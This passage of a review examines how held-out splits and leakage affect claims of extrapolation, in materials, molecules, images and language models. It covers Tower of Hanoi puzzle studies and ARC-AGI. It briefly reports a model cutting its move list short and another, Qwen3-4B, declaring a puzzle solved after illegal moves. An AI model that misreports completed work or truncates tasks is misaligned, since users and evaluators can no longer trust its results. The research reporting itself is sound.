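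Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, removed those relatives from the training data, along with redundant examples within it, and called the result PDBbind CleanSplit. When they retrained leading models on it, scores on the usual test dropped substantially. They conclude that leakage largely explained the earlier scores. A smaller training set could also have lowered them, but a network of their own kept a high score after training on the same reduced data. (That network also draws on pretrained language models, so it doesn't depend on the reduced data alone.)

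*Leak Proof PDBBind* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier reorganisation, controls the similarity of both proteins and ligands across training, validation and test sets. It also adds a new test set, built from structures deposited since 2020, as a temporal check.

### New elements and new crystal structures

Materials scientists use models to pick out promising compounds before spending time and money making them. Meredig, Antono and colleagues (2018) argued in *Can machine learning identify the next high-temperature superconductor?* that the usual scores overestimate how well models do this. They proposed holding out one cluster of similar materials at a time and comparing each model with a simple nearest-neighbour prediction.

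Clusters depend on how researchers describe the materials, which makes results from different studies hard to compare. *MatFold* (Witman and Schindler, 2024) therefore presents a program that splits data by the materials' composition or structure. It can hold out a crystal structure, a chemical formula, a chemical system (all compounds of the same set of elements, such as iron and oxygen), a single element, a row or group of the periodic table, or a type of symmetry, such as a space group.

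One of their examples is the work function, the energy needed to pull an electron out of a surface. The data contain 58,332 values for surfaces cut from only 3,716 crystals, so a random split puts surfaces of the same crystal in both the training and test sets. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The table shows its mean absolute error in thousandths of an electronvolt.

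| Held out | Error |
|---|---|
| Random surfaces | 94 |
| Crystal structures, formulas or chemical systems | About 110 |
| Elements | 149 |
| Groups of the periodic table | 218 |
| Space groups | 219 |
| Crystal systems (the broadest type of symmetry) | 272 |

For the random forest, a new type of symmetry was harder than a new element. The opposite was true for a neural network that predicted the energy needed to remove one atom from a crystal. Its error for unseen elements was about 2.5 times its error on a random split and nearly twice its error for unseen space groups. Witman and Schindler attribute the difference to the models' inputs. The random forest receives many properties of elements and little about structure, while the network receives the crystal structure directly. The difficulty of a split can therefore depend on the model.

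The second model is intended for screening compounds from new chemical systems, and a random split underestimated its error in that use by about 30%. More training data reduced the error on new chemical systems but not on new elements.

In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) created over 700 tasks from three large databases by leaving an element, a row or group of the periodic table, or a type of symmetry out of training. The models predicted formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. Their predictions were scored with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than guessing the average.

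On one database, ALIGNN, a neural network for crystals, reached an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the left-out elements. XGBoost, a much simpler method based on decision trees, did so for 68%. Both did badly on a few nonmetals, mainly hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

Leaving an element out of training may not test extrapolation, because these models receive each element as a list of properties, such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table. A missing element's properties then lie between those of its neighbours, much as 74 lies between 69 and 80 when numbers enter a network as quantities. LLM-Prop, a language model that reads a text description of each crystal, instead receives each element as a separate symbol. It did well on random splits but was the worst model on most of the left-out elements that Li and colleagues compared in detail.

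They then checked how much of each test set the training data covered. They compressed each model's representation of the materials to two dimensions and estimated how densely training examples filled the area around each test example. They counted a test example as outside the training data's coverage if this density was below a fixed threshold.

- For compounds of five or more elements, after training on simpler ones, 92% of the test data were inside the covered region. Other researchers had presented success on this task as an emergent ability of large networks.
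- For compounds containing magnesium, 76% were inside.
- For compounds containing oxygen, 87% were outside, and R² for those was close to 0. For some of the oxygen compounds inside, it was above 0.9.

Splitting by crystal symmetry had a similar weakness. A slight distortion turns a cubic crystal into one of a different symmetry type, so near-copies of cubic crystals remain in the training data even after every cubic crystal is removed.

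More training data steadily reduced the error on compounds of five or more elements. But when Li and colleagues left hydrogen out of the training set and increased the set from 10,000 to 1 million examples, the error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold, because the network increasingly overestimated their energies.

I would be cautious about two parts of this argument. Coverage depends on the representation a model learned, so if the model places oxygen compounds in the wrong area, they will also count as outside the training data. Low coverage is therefore partly a description of the failure, not an independent cause. The R² threshold of 0.95 is also lenient. ALIGNN's R² on a random split was 0.996, which leaves 0.4% of the variation unexplained, against 5% at 0.95. If the test sets vary equally, errors at the threshold are about 3.5 times as large. Results called "robust" therefore fit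 better with the higher errors Witman and Schindler found for new elements than that word suggests.

### Photographs of the same place

Photographs taken close together in space or time can leak information between training and test sets as badly as related molecules can. Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026) studied this in *Beyond the Performance Illusion* using VisDrone, a collection of 10,209 images from 288 drone videos. A random split can put one frame in the training set and the next in the test set, so a network can score well by remembering the background.

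One method keeps all frames of a video together where records allow. It then measures similarity with a pretrained vision network, links similar images or videos into clusters, and keeps each cluster on one side of the split between training and test data. The clusters it found in photographs of wheat fields from around the world closely matched the true regions, although the method had no location data.

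The table shows how well validation scores predicted test scores for a small object-detection network. The scores are mean average precision, which measures how well the network finds and locates objects, with a maximum of 100. The wheat test images come from regions in Asia that are not represented in the training images.

| Images | Validation split | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
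| Wheat fields | Random | 80.0 | 61.5 |
| Wheat fields | By cluster | 70.0 | 62.5 |
| Drone videos | Random | 38.0 | 29.1 |
| Drone videos | By cluster | 30.6 | 29.2 |
| Blood cells | Random | 92.4 | 85.6 |
| Blood cells | By cluster | 87.2 | 87.5 |

The cluster split mostly changed the estimate of the network's performance, while the performance itself stayed about the same. It closed nearly the whole gap between the two for drone videos and blood cells, but a gap of 7.5 points remained for wheat, probably because the Asian fields differ more from the training regions than those regions differ from each other. Patil and colleagues give no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

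### Holding out the extremes

Barnard's BenchMake selects extreme examples for the test set without using groups or clusters. It uses non-negative matrix factorisation to compute extreme profiles, or archetypes, whose mixtures approximate every example in the data. It then puts the real example closest to each archetype into the test set. The procedure involves no random choice, so other researchers can reproduce the split exactly.

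For eight of ten scientific data sets, random forests scored lower on the BenchMake test set than on the alternatives. Barnard considers a split better when the training and test data differ more statistically. That criterion is reasonable for a stress test, but she had no production data to show that the scores predict performance in use.

Researchers can also sort examples by the value the model must predict and hold out the highest ones for testing. This suits a search for record-breaking materials, where a model that never predicts beyond its training range is useless for the search, even if it is accurate on ordinary compounds.

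### What strict splits cost

Holding out whole groups makes the training data less varied. On real molecules and proteins, Lavertu and colleagues removed either whole families or the same number of random examples from training, and removing families hurt performance more. A strict split can therefore underestimate how well a final model performs after developers retrain it on all the data, including the held-out families.

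Labels can also become unbalanced. If one hospital treats most of the severe cases, holding out that hospital leaves few severe cases for training. BenchMake does not use labels, and its test set of retinal photographs had an uneven mix of disease grades. Patil and colleagues reduce the imbalance by placing the largest clusters first, in a way that keeps the mix of classes similar across subsets, and then filling the remaining space with small clusters. MatFold lets users limit how common a held-out element may be. If 90% of the compounds contain oxygen, holding out oxygen would leave only 10% of the data for training.

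With few groups, the result depends heavily on which ones the researchers hold out. In the work-function data, the error was 1,178 when Witman and Schindler held out fluorine, compared with an average of 149 for elements that were neither very rare nor very common. Hsu, Schlesinger and colleagues (2025), in *FIRE-GNN*, used MatFold to hold out five randomly chosen elements: ytterbium, zinc, holmium, tungsten and technetium. All five are metals, so this split doesn't test the nonmetals on which earlier models failed worst. Their other split, by periodic-table group, does include fluorine and chlorine.

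A test can also be harder than the intended use. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues raised this objection to holding out whole regions in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021). Someone who maps a forest from samples spread across it mostly predicts values for places near a sample. Holding out whole regions tests predictions far from any sample, and in their experiments it made maps look much less accurate than they were.

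In BELKA, a 2024 competition to predict which molecules bind to certain proteins, every training molecule contained a ring called a triazine core, and no molecule in one part of the test set did. According to *ReLaG*, none of about 2,000 teams beat random guessing on that part. No threshold made those test molecules look like new groups from the same source as the training data, so the organisers could have detected the mismatch by checking the unlabelled molecules before anyone trained a model.

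Sometimes a milder split matches the intended use better. When MatFold holds out iron, it can still keep compounds that contain only iron and one other element in the training set. Witman and Schindler used this option for their atom-removal data because they could calculate data for at least one simple oxide of every metal of interest. A chemist who can easily obtain such data before screening complex compounds does not need a model trained without iron compounds.

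## How can extrapolation be tested in a language model trained on unknown data?

Testing extrapolation with a held-out split requires knowing what the model trained on. For most large language models, only the developer knows this, and the training text is so large that few properties or combinations of them are certain to be missing from it. If that text contains thousands of sums with a 7 in the tens place, a model later fine-tuned on a set without such sums has still trained on them.

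In *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested models on 401 arithmetic questions. They did not know which questions were in-distribution for a model like ChatGPT, so they sorted them into an easy group that training might have covered and a hard group that it probably had not. GPT-4 answered 100% of the easy group and 67% of the hard group correctly, compared with 100% and 49% for ChatGPT and 92% and 22% for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model.

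The less familiar questions are also harder to work out, so the gap in scores reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty. ChatGPT correctly multiplied whole numbers below 100 every time but failed on every product of numbers up to 100,000. For 71,786 × 21,638 it gave 1,551,402,068; the correct answer is 1,553,305,468. The first three digits and the last two are right, but a rough estimate and the final digits of the two numbers would be enough to produce them. The score doesn't show whether the model had no general method for multiplication or had one and made a mistake in the middle.

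Researchers have since found better substitutes for a held-out split, but each leaves another explanation open.

| Test | What a high score makes unlikely | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Problems published after training ended | The model recalled the exact problem | It recalled similar, older problems |
| Familiar problems with new names and numbers | It recalled the original answer | It interpolated within a familiar type of problem |
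| Familiar problems under changed rules | It relied on the usual rule | Training also covered the changed rule |
| Private or newly generated tasks | It recalled the test items | It trained on tasks of the same kind |
| Problems of growing size | It used a stored list of small cases | Training included equally large cases |

### Words the model met in pretraining

Pretraining can expose a model to uses of words that a benchmark deliberately leaves out of its training set. In COGS, Kim and Linzen restricted words such as "hedgehog" to one context in training. A network trained from scratch therefore never encounters "hedgehog" as an object before the test, but T5 almost certainly did in the web text used to pretrain it.

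In *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* (2022), Kim, Linzen and Smolensky tested how much exposure to words during pretraining affects scores on COGS. They took the words that COGS restricts to certain contexts in its training set and replaced them with invented strings of letters, or with new tokens whose embeddings had not been pretrained. T5's scores fell in both cases, and fell further with the new tokens. The drop was also larger for models pretrained on more data. They concluded that earlier work had overestimated how well pretrained models generalise on COGS.

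*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) includes a control for whether nonsense words are simply harder to learn. When the words changed, pretrained models did drastically worse, but models without pretraining did not. The new words were no harder in themselves, since "hedgehog" is as arbitrary as any invented string to a network trained from scratch. They may still be harder for a pretrained model, whose tokenizer can break an unfamiliar string into odd pieces, so the drop is probably an upper estimate of what exposure contributed.

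Pretraining can improve scores in ways other than exposing a model to the test words. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, tested models pretrained only on languages other than English, or only on program code. These models did significantly better on SCAN and COGS than models trained from scratch, although both benchmarks are in English. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made results worse, so something about language and code other than vocabulary seems to carry over. A high COGS score from a pretrained model can therefore reflect both a real gain in generalisation and exposure to the test words during pretraining.

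### New problems and rewritten ones

The simplest way to avoid leakage is to use problems that did not exist when training ended. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 30 new problems each year. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, compared models on the 2024 and 2025 exams. The models did worse on the 2025 exam, although human contestants did better on it. If the 2025 exam was no harder, the models may have benefited from seeing the 2024 exam in training.

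This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. With 30 problems and an accuracy around 50%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. A recent date is also weak evidence that a problem's content is new, since a new competition problem may need the same trick as an old one. The cutoff date must be right too, because a developer who trains a model further after its stated cutoff may add the problems that a tester regards as new.

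Rewriting a familiar problem gives more control over what changes. For GSM-Symbolic (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 grade-school word problems from the popular GSM8K collection into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Accuracy varied between versions of the same question. When only the numbers changed, accuracy fell for all models, though only slightly for the strongest ones. Adding a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

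A drop in accuracy after the numbers are changed suggests that the model had partly memorised the original questions. But if accuracy doesn't drop, that is weak evidence of extrapolation, because the new numbers are about as large as the old ones and the steps are identical. This test is close to a random split in the addition task. Adding an irrelevant clause is a larger change, and a failure there more plausibly comes from a shortcut, such as using every number in the question.

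Counterfactual tasks change the rules of a familiar task. In ordinary notation, 35 + 46 = 81. In base 9, the units add up to eleven, which is one nine and two left over, so you write 2 and carry 1, and the answer is 82. The procedure is still column addition, but you carry at nine rather than ten. Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models on this and ten other altered tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), with control questions to check that the models had understood the altered condition. The models often did better than chance, but consistently worse than on the usual versions.

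A model that had learned column addition as a general method for any base should have lost little accuracy. But people also slow down and make mistakes in base 9, so a model could know the rule and still lose some accuracy. Both studies tested models from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. Later training data may also include the published altered tasks, which would make them less unusual.

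### Puzzles that grow

Shojaee and colleagues turned from mathematics exams to puzzles because a puzzle can grow while its rules stay the same. They used four:

| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 |
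| River Crossing | Take N actors and their N agents across a river, never leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for N = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of N blocks | Roughly proportional to N |

The prompt states the rules, and the model must list every move. A simulator then checks each move. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt for the main models. They focused on "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of working before they answer. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a version of the same model that answers without this working.

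On small puzzles, the models without extended thinking did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to produce fewer tokens, although most had plenty left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

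Two other findings are more relevant to extrapolation. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help with Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, and the models still failed at about the same sizes. They also failed at inconsistent points. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but made an error before move 50 with 12. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the entire 1,023-move solution for 10, so a model that always used the standard procedure would make the same opening moves in both puzzles.

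Sizes aren't comparable across puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks (31 moves) almost every time, but failed River Crossing with 3 pairs (11 moves). Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the model may have seen few of them. If so, what looks like a limit on size may be a limit on what the training text contained. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), which uses the same four puzzles, instead attributes the limits to how local the effect of each move is, how many moves are possible, and how fast the solution lengthens as the puzzle grows.

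### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025) soon replied to the paper in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he credits mostly to the language model Claude Opus. He argued that the collapse came from the design of the test. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet the original experiments included such cases and counted them as failures. Long Tower of Hanoi solutions also take more tokens than the models could write.

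The next table shows the calculations for the second point, using Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move. The last column gives the chance that a hypothetical model would make no errors in a solution if it had an independent 99.9% chance of getting each move right.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the final list | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
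| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

A limit of 64,000 tokens is too small for a full list of moves with 13 disks. But most of the models' accuracy collapsed before 9 disks, which Lawsen concedes is far below the limit. He argues that the models chose to stop early, citing an output in which one said it would cut its list short. Stopping early can't explain all the failures, because many lists contained errors long before length became a problem. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first illegal move typically came around move 40 with 8 disks and within about the first 100 moves with 10.

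Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy, though from too few trials for a firm statistical conclusion. Writing a program avoids having to list all 32,767 moves. But the program is a textbook example that the models have very likely seen, as Shojaee and colleagues point out, so they may have recalled it. The experiment shows that the models could state a general rule, but it doesn't test whether they could carry it out, as the original test did.

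Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of the criticism and removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They kept their conclusion on River Crossing because most models had already failed on the three-pair puzzle, which can be solved.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep the output limit from affecting Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from 4 disks on and often moving disks back and forth without end.

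Even with shorter answers, the model must still get every one right. If each request covers 10 moves, 8 disks take 26 requests, and a model that gets 95% of requests right will solve the whole puzzle only 26% of the time. The result rules out the output limit as the full explanation, but it doesn't rule out a small, steady error rate.

The results for River Crossing were very different. When tested only on solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle is easier because one pattern solves it: two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Every actor stays with the right agent, and 100 pairs take 197 crossings. No such simple pattern works with a boat for three, so a solution of 11 moves can require more search than one of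 197. Making a puzzle larger therefore doesn't test whether a model can continue a procedure unless the same procedure still works at the larger size.

### Small errors that add up

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a different explanation of the collapse. They suggest that a model may follow the right procedure but carry it out with slight noise. At each step of a long repetitive task, it should attend to a few relevant tokens, but it gives a little weight to many irrelevant ones. This is related to the spreading of attention that makes longer inputs difficult for Transformers. Their argument runs as follows:

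1. The noise pushes the model's internal output away from the correct value.
2. Because the same few symbols keep recurring, many of these pushes point the same way. The typical size of the error then grows in proportion to the length c of the task.
3. The model writes a wrong token once the error exceeds a threshold.

If the error can point in q independent directions and follows a normal distribution in each, the accuracy a is the probability that its total size stays below the threshold:

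a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r measures the noise, Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. When q = 2, the formula reduces to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this case, for r = 0.0001, with a model that has the same chance of error at every step. That chance is set so that the two agree at length 100.

| Length c | Accumulating noise | Constant chance of error |
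|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 91% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

Accumulating noise leaves short tasks almost untouched and then produces a steep fall, with no change of method along the way. Raju and Netrapalli report that a constant chance of error fits real results poorly, while their formula fits well on most of eight tasks. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with about 200,000 prompts. (Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which developed the two Gemini models.)

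In Raju and Netrapalli's version of Tower of Hanoi, the model had to give the first c moves with 10 disks, which were labelled in random order so that a memorised solution would not help. The prompt also gave a simple rule for choosing the disk at each move. Accuracy still collapsed, as it had when Shojaee and colleagues supplied an algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues interpret a model's failure to execute given steps as a limitation in reasoning, while Raju and Netrapalli attribute it to noise because they think the rule left nothing to reason about.

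The good fit alone isn't proof, since a curve with two adjustable numbers can match many gradual declines. Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out one source of random error by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next token. The model still collapsed, and did so earlier on two of the puzzles. But this method removes only the randomness in choosing tokens. The noise that Raju and Netrapalli describe would remain, because it arises before that step, inside the attention mechanism.

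If they are right, a collapse on long puzzles is weak evidence about extrapolation. The same errors would build up at lengths that training covered, and better attention would delay the collapse without the model learning any new rule. One of their results does suggest that a model failed to learn a single rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition varied erratically with length and did not follow the formula, but it did when the prompt required one specific digit-by-digit method. They suspect that the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths.

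Researchers still disagree about whether larger models reason or match patterns. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and four other models on nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond a threshold of complexity that differed between puzzles. They had proposed that accuracy should decline gradually if a model is genuinely reasoning and abruptly if it is matching patterns, so they interpreted the sharp falls as a sign of brittle heuristics.

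That test doesn't separate the two, because any steady error rate per move makes accuracy fall sharply as disks are added. Each added disk doubles the length of the Tower of Hanoi solution, so even the hypothetical model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve 77% of puzzles with 8 disks but only 2% with 12. Utsho and colleagues give the same formula for compounding errors.

The kind of mistake can be more informative than the problem size at which mistakes begin. *BeyondBench* (2025), a benchmark designed to resist contamination, includes an attempt by the small model Qwen3-4B, without extended thinking, at Tower of Hanoi with 7 disks. The model made 22 correct moves and then put disk 5 on top of disk 3. This also broke the simplest pattern in the shortest solution, where every odd-numbered move shifts the smallest disk. The model kept making illegal moves and declared the puzzle solved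 at move 63, the number of moves needed for 6 disks, while 7 disks need 127. This is only one example, but it looks more like an imitation of solutions the model had seen than a sound procedure with one slip.

### Models trained on known data

In all of these tests, researchers infer from a model's behaviour what its training data might have contained. They can avoid the guesswork by training a model themselves. For *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on transformations of letter strings. One transformation shifts each letter along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns APPLE into NCCYR. Another rotates the positions of the letters. The models learned to write out the intermediate strings, as a reasoning model writes out its working.

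Zhao and colleagues could then change one thing at a time:

- the task, by requiring a transformation or a sequence of transformations that was missing from training
- the length, by changing the number of letters or the number of steps
- the format, by inserting, deleting or altering parts of the prompt

The models did almost perfectly on new strings of the kind they were trained on and poorly when the test differed from that kind. Some wrote fluent reasoning that led to a wrong answer. A little more training on the new kind of problem usually fixed the failure, but Zhao and colleagues regard this as an extension of what the model had seen rather than real generalisation. They conclude that such written reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and fails outside them.

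Researchers who train a network only on letter puzzles know its training data, so they can say exactly what is new in a test. No one can do this for a commercial model. But letter puzzles alone may give the network little evidence that two transformations can combine freely, or that strings can be longer or shorter than those in training. SCAN has the same problem, since nothing in its training data shows that "jump" can take an adverb.

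OMEGA takes a middle course by fine-tuning existing models on known problems. In *OMEGA: Can LLMs Reason Outside the Box in Math?* (2025), Sun, Hu and colleagues used programs to generate matching training and test problems in areas such as geometry, algebra and number theory. They built three kinds of split:

| Split | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Problems of one type, up to a certain complexity | More complex problems of that type |
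| Compositional | Two skills, each practised separately | Problems that need both together |
| Transformative | Problems that a familiar method solves | Problems that need a different, often unusual method |

Fine-tuning Qwen models clearly improved their results on the exploratory tests, but helped much less on the compositional ones and little or not at all on the transformative ones. Since the original models had already trained on data the researchers did not choose, the test problems are new only relative to the fine-tuning data. The experiment is a good measure of transfer, which is how much practice on one set of problems helps with another. The weak transformative result is less surprising than the others because the fine-tuning problems contain no example of the method the test requires.

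It is uncertain how far results from small models carry over to large ones. *CELLARC* (Lžičař, 2025) compares both on the same tasks. Its tasks use cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from the colours around it. A model sees five rows, each before and after the rule is applied, and must predict the result for a sixth.

In the simplest version, with two colours and a rule that depends on a cell and its two neighbours, there are eight possible windows of three cells. If the examples contain six of them, a solver can look those up but has to infer the other two. The structure of the rule can help. Under a "totalistic" rule, only the sum of the window matters, so a solver that has seen the result for 0-1-1 can infer it for 1-1-0. Lžičař uses "coverage" to mean the share of the sixth row's windows that appear in the examples. He put the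 tasks with the lowest coverage and the most chaotic rules into the extrapolation split, while the interpolation split resembles the training data.

The table shows the percentage of cells predicted correctly. The Transformer has about 10 million weights and was trained on CellARC. GPT-5, set to high reasoning effort, was given only the examples in the prompt.

| Solver | Test tasks per split | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
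|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 62.3 | 48.1 |
| Transformer | The same 100 | 61.2 | 28.1 |
| Transformer | 1,000 | 58.0 | 32.4 |
| Looking up windows from the examples | 1,000 | 52.5 | 29.8 |
| Always predicting the most common colour | 1,000 | 50.4 | 28.2 |

On the interpolation tasks, the small Transformer nearly matched GPT-5. On the extrapolation tasks, it was 20 points behind, and on the full set it did only a little better than a method that repeats the most common colour. As Lžičař enlarged his Transformer from about 100,000 to 10 million weights, the gap between its interpolation and extrapolation scores grew from 21.2 to 25.6 points. GPT-5's gap was 14.2 points, so results from small networks alone would have wrongly suggested that the gap keeps growing with size.

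GPT-5's lead doesn't establish that it extrapolated. The extrapolation split is defined by its distance from CellARC's training set, which GPT-5 wasn't trained on for this test, so for GPT-5 the two splits are an easier and a harder set of puzzles. Cellular automata are also a well-known subject, and Lžičař suggests that broad pretraining may help a model search through familiar families of rules. Totalistic rules make up 87% of the extrapolation tasks, so knowing that family would help a great deal. The comparison does show that the failure of a small network trained on one task is a poor guide to whether a large pretrained model will fail.

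### ARC-AGI

The best-known private test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI), was designed with unknown training data in mind. François Chollet introduced it in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, and the organisers, now the ARC Prize Foundation, keep some tasks unpublished. They also check that people can solve them. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with interactive environments whose rules and goals the player must discover by acting.

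| Version | System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Best system at launch | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | September 2026 | 99.9% |

These gains show that systems built on neural networks can solve such tasks. If the unpublished tasks stayed private, the gains are also hard to explain by recall of the answers. By July 2026, the 3.0% score from May 2025 was no longer good evidence that language models couldn't infer unfamiliar rules from a few examples, though that had been a reasonable conclusion at the time.

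It is harder to say whether the later models extrapolated further. Once a benchmark is public, developers know its format and can generate any number of similar puzzles for training. The rule in a hidden task may then differ from every rule in the training puzzles but combine operations that thousands of them used, such as reflecting a shape or filling an enclosed area. The task would be new but well within the range of what the model had practised. The rise from 3.0% to 92.5% could come from models inferring new rules better, training data becoming more similar to the test, or both, and outsiders can't measure how much each contributed.

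The two September results on ARC-AGI-3 are for the same model on the same day, but with different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it can see of its earlier actions. The ARC Prize Foundation treats the standard harness as the basis for fair comparisons between models. The other harness uses OpenAI's context-management features, and it raised the score by 37 points without changing the model's weights. Many failures on the standard harness therefore can't have come from an inability to work out the rules, since the model evidently could work them out when the software helped it keep track of what it had already tried.

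## What else can explain a low score on a held-out split?

Scores on held-out splits can depend on more than what a model has learned, as with GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3. People usually conclude from a low score that a network has not learned the rule, because a network that had learned it would get the held-out examples right. The logic is valid, but the premise assumes that only a missing rule can produce a wrong answer.

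Researchers often want to conclude more broadly that networks of a certain design can't learn the rule from data of this kind. To do so, they must also assume that they trained the network well, that another run would have ended the same way, and that the training data provided some basis for learning the intended rule rather than another that fits the same data.

### Settings chosen on the wrong data

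Researchers usually choose the training settings that score best on a validation set. With a held-out split, they have to decide whether the validation set should resemble the training data or the test data.

Keysers and colleagues chose their hyperparameters on a random split of CFQ and kept them for all the other splits and for SCAN. Tuning on validation data with the same new combinations as the test set would have leaked information about the test. They point out that tuning on a random split measures how well a trained model handles a test distribution that nobody knew in advance, while tuning on test-like data measures how well an architecture can do when researchers prepare it for one known distribution. A low score after tuning on a random split is therefore weak evidence about how well the architecture could do if it were tuned for the test distribution.

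Stopping training too early can greatly lower a network's score on a held-out split, as Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed in *The Devil is in the Detail*. In the original COGS experiments, Kim and Linzen ended training when the result on validation data stopped improving (early stopping). Their validation data resembled the training data, and the networks soon got almost all of it right. In some runs, accuracy on the generalisation set at that point was less than half of what it later became. Switching off early stopping in the original code raised the Transformer's accuracy from 35% to 65%. Csordás and colleagues reached 81% with a fixed learning rate and a few other changes.

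Ordinary validation data couldn't have guided these choices. Models using three different ways of scaling the numbers that represent words and positions all scored 100% on it, but they scored 62%, 78% and 80% on the generalisation set.

The table compares earlier Transformer results with the best variant that Csordás and colleagues trained, in per cent.

| Held-out split | Earlier result | Best variant |
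|---|---|---|
| COGS | 35 | 81 |
| PCFG SET, systematicity | 72 | 96 |
| PCFG SET, productivity | 50 | 85 |
| CFQ, longer answers | About 66 | 81 |
| CFQ, maximum compound divergence | 19 | 20 |

On PCFG SET, much of the gain came from training more than nine times as long, which alone raised systematicity to 87% and productivity to 65%. Scores on CFQ's most distant splits hardly changed, but Csordás and colleagues kept the original settings there, so a wider search might have helped. The COGS results are better evidence that settings don't fully explain low scores, because the improved Transformer still failed on new sentence structures.

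Csordás and colleagues found the problem with early stopping by looking at the generalisation set, which Keysers and colleagues had warned against. Csordás and colleagues propose giving each benchmark a second held-out set for validation that is easier than the test set. For a length split, researchers could choose settings on somewhat longer examples and test on much longer ones. They also advise choosing by accuracy rather than by loss, the error measure that training minimises. On one CFQ split, loss rose even as accuracy improved, because the loss on wrong answers grew by more than the loss on right answers fell.

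Image recognition has the same problem. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven image collections. Each collection has several domains, such as photographs and cartoons. A network trains on all but one domain and is tested on the one left out. For each algorithm and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings and used three methods to pick the best.

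| Data used to pick the settings | Ordinary training, all seven collections | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further examples from the training domains | 67.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 63.8 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
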